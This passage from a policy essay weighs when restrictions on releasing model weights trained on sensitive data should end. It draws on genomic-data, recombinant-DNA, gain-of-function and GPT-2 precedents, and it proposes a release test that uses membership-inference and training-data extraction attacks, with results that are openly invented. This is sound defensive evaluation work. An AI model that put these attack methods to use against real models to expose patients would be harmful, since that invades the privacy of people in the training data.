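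In the formula 3/(*nd*), *n* is the number of releases that attackers could have reached. It is zero for withheld files, so however many years pass without a known case, the formula gives no upper limit on how often people would misuse the files if they were open.

A restriction prevents researchers from observing how attackers would behave, but they can still test whether an attack works while the model's weights stay in a secure environment. To learn whether anyone outside research would use the attack, they have to look at similar material that is already public.

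### The comparison that open genetic data supplied

NHGRI notes that geneticists continued to publish summary results elsewhere while NIH kept its tables closed. In 2010, Johnson and colleagues still found 84 studies with open results for 500 or more SNPs. By 2018, NIH knew of no attack outside research. With no known attacks, and if those 84 studies were the only targets, the 95% upper bound on the share misused would be about 4% if people noticed every case, 18% if they noticed one in five, and 71% if they noticed one in 20.

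These figures are much stronger evidence against organised misuse than against private snooping, which people rarely notice. The true bounds could be tighter, because more results became public after 2010, or looser, because some of the 84 studies were too large to be good targets.

A comparison with open data is also useful only if a successful attack on that data would reveal something similar. Neither gnomAD nor the large psychiatric collaborations could serve as a comparison for a small study of a stigmatising condition, so NIH was right to keep an exception for sensitive studies.

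A regulator could make the same kind of comparison with medical models whose weights are already public. If hundreds of them went several years without a known attack, that would be some evidence that few people are interested in attacking them, but it wouldn't show whether a new model exposes the patients in its training data.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar trap in the 1970s, when they learned to join genes from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to warn him against putting such genes into bacteria that can live in the human gut.

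In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as adding resistance genes to bacteria whose species lacked them, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids. There was no known case of harm. *Trust in Science* explains that the difficulty was studying the dangers without breaking the ban meant to prevent them.

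About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under containment, such as secure laboratories. The containment would match the estimated risk of each experiment (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the principles). They postponed the most dangerous experiments. They also agreed that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as they learned more.

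NIH issued guidelines based on this agreement in July 1976 but gave no clear procedure for revising them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, considers the lack of a clear procedure a bigger problem than the strictness of the rules. In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, Walters explains that proposals to relax the guidelines could look like attempts to violate them. Fredrickson complains in the book that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

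The first major revision of the recombinant DNA guidelines took until December 1978. NIH then relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained. Some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the rules voluntary, but Fredrickson kept it as a source of expert advice and public reassurance. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

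The recombinant DNA rules could loosen because scientists kept working under them, and their results gave the committee evidence about the risks. The nearest equivalent for AI is a secure environment where approved researchers attack restricted models. But evidence about recombinant DNA carried over between laboratories much better than evidence about leaks carries over between models. If a weakened strain of bacteria couldn't survive outside one laboratory, others could use it with some confidence. Testing a hundred models for leaks can't show that the next one is safe, because it was trained differently and on different patients' data. Someone infected in a laboratory is also more likely to notice than a patient whose diagnosis a stranger has inferred.

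### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses if they were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. Under the terms in U.S. Government (2014), the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. The terms also included a timetable of less than a year and an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

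The gain-of-function funding pause lasted more than three years. The government's biosecurity advisers took 19 months to deliver recommendations that were due in about six. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but the health department didn't adopt its own version until December. NIH lifted the pause the same day (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

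The U.S. Government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) let an agency resume funding the experiments once it had a suitable procedure for reviewing each project. Officials did not have to find that the experiments were safe, but each review had to establish, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work equally well. The guidance also let officials remove a pathogen from the restricted category if new information justified it, and called for an evaluation within a year of adoption.

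Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the new system a small step forward but saw a loophole. Researchers can always show that there is no safer method if they ask a narrow enough question, such as whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty. AI developers could use the same loophole by defining the benefit of a release so narrowly that only open weights would provide it. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have liked to see the system working before the pause ended. Having a working review system first is even more useful for open weights, because a regulator can't undo a release that a faulty review allowed.

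The government later reversed its position on pathogen research. After a presidential order in May 2025, NIH stopped accepting funding applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the funding ban a standing policy in July. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

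The new ban shows why this precedent is a poor guide to open weights. The government could stop funding future experiments in 2025 even though it had allowed them in 2017, but a regulator can't take back the weights of a model that leaks information once they have been released.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it was concerned that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

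OpenAI then released larger versions in stages:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about misuse |
| May | 355 million | Other groups could already train similar models |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Staged release partly avoids the evidential trap, because people have access to the early versions and the developer can watch for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and forums known for spreading disinformation. OpenAI saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues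 acknowledged that the monitoring would probably have missed misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

OpenAI also had evidence that didn't depend on spotting misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so the final release added little to the risk of convincing fake text. Other groups had also replicated the model, so withholding it protected people less. The replication argument doesn't apply to a model trained on a clinic's private notes.

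None of the findings that OpenAI published with the final release of GPT-2 concerned the privacy of people in the training data. Researchers later extracted passages of that data from copies of the model that OpenAI could not withdraw. OpenAI could not have discovered this risk by watching forums for spammers, as it had done for nine months.

Releasing smaller versions first is also a poor way to test for leaks, because larger models can memorise more. If the danger is to patients in the training data, a developer should release the same model to progressively larger groups of people, starting with approved researchers.

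### Ways to end a restriction

A restriction can last for years simply because nobody gets round to ending it. It therefore matters what happens under each rule if officials or developers do nothing:

| Rule | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a fixed date | The 2026 pathogen policy, at least every four years | The restriction continues |
| Expiry unless renewed | None of the three precedents | The restriction ends |
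| Applicant has to show that the risk is acceptable | Gain-of-function research from 2017 | The project stays blocked |
| Exception for sensitive data | NIH's 2018 rule for summary results | Most data opens |
| Staged release | GPT-2 | Access stays at the current stage |

A review date is better than nothing, and NIH's 2025 pause on sharing genomic models doesn't have one. OpenAI kept its promise to revisit its GPT-2 decision after six months, but that decision was entirely its own. The gain-of-function timetable depended on several bodies and slipped by more than two years. Officials can also hold a review on time without reaching a decision.

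An expiry clause ends a restriction unless those who want to keep it can give a reason to renew it. This would have suited the genomic tables, because Visscher and Hill's formula was available by 2009 and NIH could have restricted the small studies again, at least for anyone who hadn't yet copied them. Automatic expiry is dangerous for model weights because a missed deadline could allow an irreversible release. A safer version would let a ban on a whole class of models expire but still require each model to pass a test. For example, NIH could end its pause after 12 months unless it published evidence for an extension, and teams could then share any model that passed.

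Requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough works only if they know what evidence would count. Nobody can prove that no attack will ever succeed, so without a defined test the requirement amounts to a permanent ban.

Exceptions for sensitive data let a regulator open most material without first settling the hardest cases. But the institution deciding what is sensitive may never have measured how exposed its participants are. For models, a test can measure that exposure.

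Releasing a model to approved users first is useful only if they look for data leaks. Vetted scientists are unlikely to snoop on patients, so a year without attacks from them is weak evidence about what strangers would do. The developer should therefore ask some of them to attack the model. It also has to trust them with the weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them 12 days after the service began.

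### A release test for a model of patient records

Suppose a hospital group wants to publish a language model fine-tuned on patients' notes. It has notes from 60,000 patients, and before training it sets aside 20,000 of them at random. It trains the model on the other 40,000. The following conditions for release are illustrative, and a regulator could reasonably choose different numbers:

1. Before seeing any results, the hospital and the tester agree on a list of attacks. It includes LiRA with at least 64 reference models, adapted to combine all of a patient's notes, and a fixed amount of time for the tester to try other ideas.
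2. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of the patients who were set aside, no attack flags more than 1% of those in the training data.
3. The 1% ceiling also applies separately to each group on an agreed list, such as patients with HIV or a particular rare disease. The 95% upper limit has to be below the ceiling, so that a small group can't pass by luck.
4. Given 50 tokens from anywhere in a training note, the model has less than a 0.1% chance of producing the next 50 exactly. Standard phrases that also appear in other patients' notes don't count.
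5. An independent tester runs the attacks and publishes the results, whether the model passes or fails.

The 1% ceiling is ten times the false-positive rate, the same ratio suggested earlier as a reason to impose a restriction. The ceiling is fairly generous, since an attacker could still correctly flag up to 400 of the 40,000 patients.

Here are some invented results for the strongest attack:

| Group | Training patients flagged | Set-aside patients flagged | True-positive rate | 95% upper limit | Result |
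|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 of 40,000 | 20 of 20,000 | 0.3% | 0.35% | Pass |
| HIV | 2 of 900 | 0 of 450 | 0.2% | 0.7% | Pass |
| Rare kidney disease | 8 of 400 | 0 of 200 | 2% | 3.6% | Fail |
| Inherited disorder | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 4.9% | Too few to tell |

The model easily passes on average but fails for the kidney patients, so the hospital can't publish it yet. If the attack had also flagged 4 of the 200 kidney patients set aside from training, the rate would have been 2% in both groups, and the attack would probably have been reacting to unusual notes rather than to membership.

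The attack flagged none of the 60 patients with the inherited disorder, but 60 is too few to show that the true rate of flags is below 1%. Showing that would take about 300 patients, even if none were flagged. The hospital could train several versions of the model on different random selections of patients and combine the results, though testing the same 60 people repeatedly gives less information than testing new ones. It could also leave these patients' records out of the training data or keep the model under controlled access.

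The tester should run the extraction test on every patient's notes, which is feasible for someone who has the weights. Finding nothing in a random sample of 5,000 patients would still leave an upper limit of 0.06% on the share of patients whose notes can be extracted, or 24 of the 40,000.

The hospital can retrain the model with less overfitting and try again, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If the true rate for a group of 300 is 1.5%, a single test has about a 1% chance of flagging nobody. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one such result rises to about 10%. The tester should therefore publish the failed attempts too.

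The hospital shouldn't choose the tester or be able to cut off the tester's access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board decide who examines a model during a staged release, partly so that auditors don't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Here the tester would also need the patients' notes, so it would have to work inside the hospital's secure environment.

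### What the test could miss

A model that passes now could fail against a later attack. Suppose that three years after release, someone invents an attack that finds four times as many members at the same false-positive rate. The overall true-positive rate would rise from 0.3% to 1.2%, above the ceiling, and the attack would work on every copy people had already downloaded.

Differential privacy could close this gap. If the guarantee covers everything a patient contributed and ε is below about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), no present or future attack can have a true-positive rate more than ten times its false-positive rate, apart from the small allowance δ. The tester would then mainly need to check that the hospital had implemented the method correctly. However, the model could be much less accurate.

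Without that guarantee, the tester can add a safety margin by giving its attacks advantages that outsiders don't have today, such as reference models trained on other patients from the same hospital. A model that passes under those conditions can withstand some improvement in real attacks, though nobody can say how much. The tester also can't predict from the results which diagnoses will become more dangerous to reveal.
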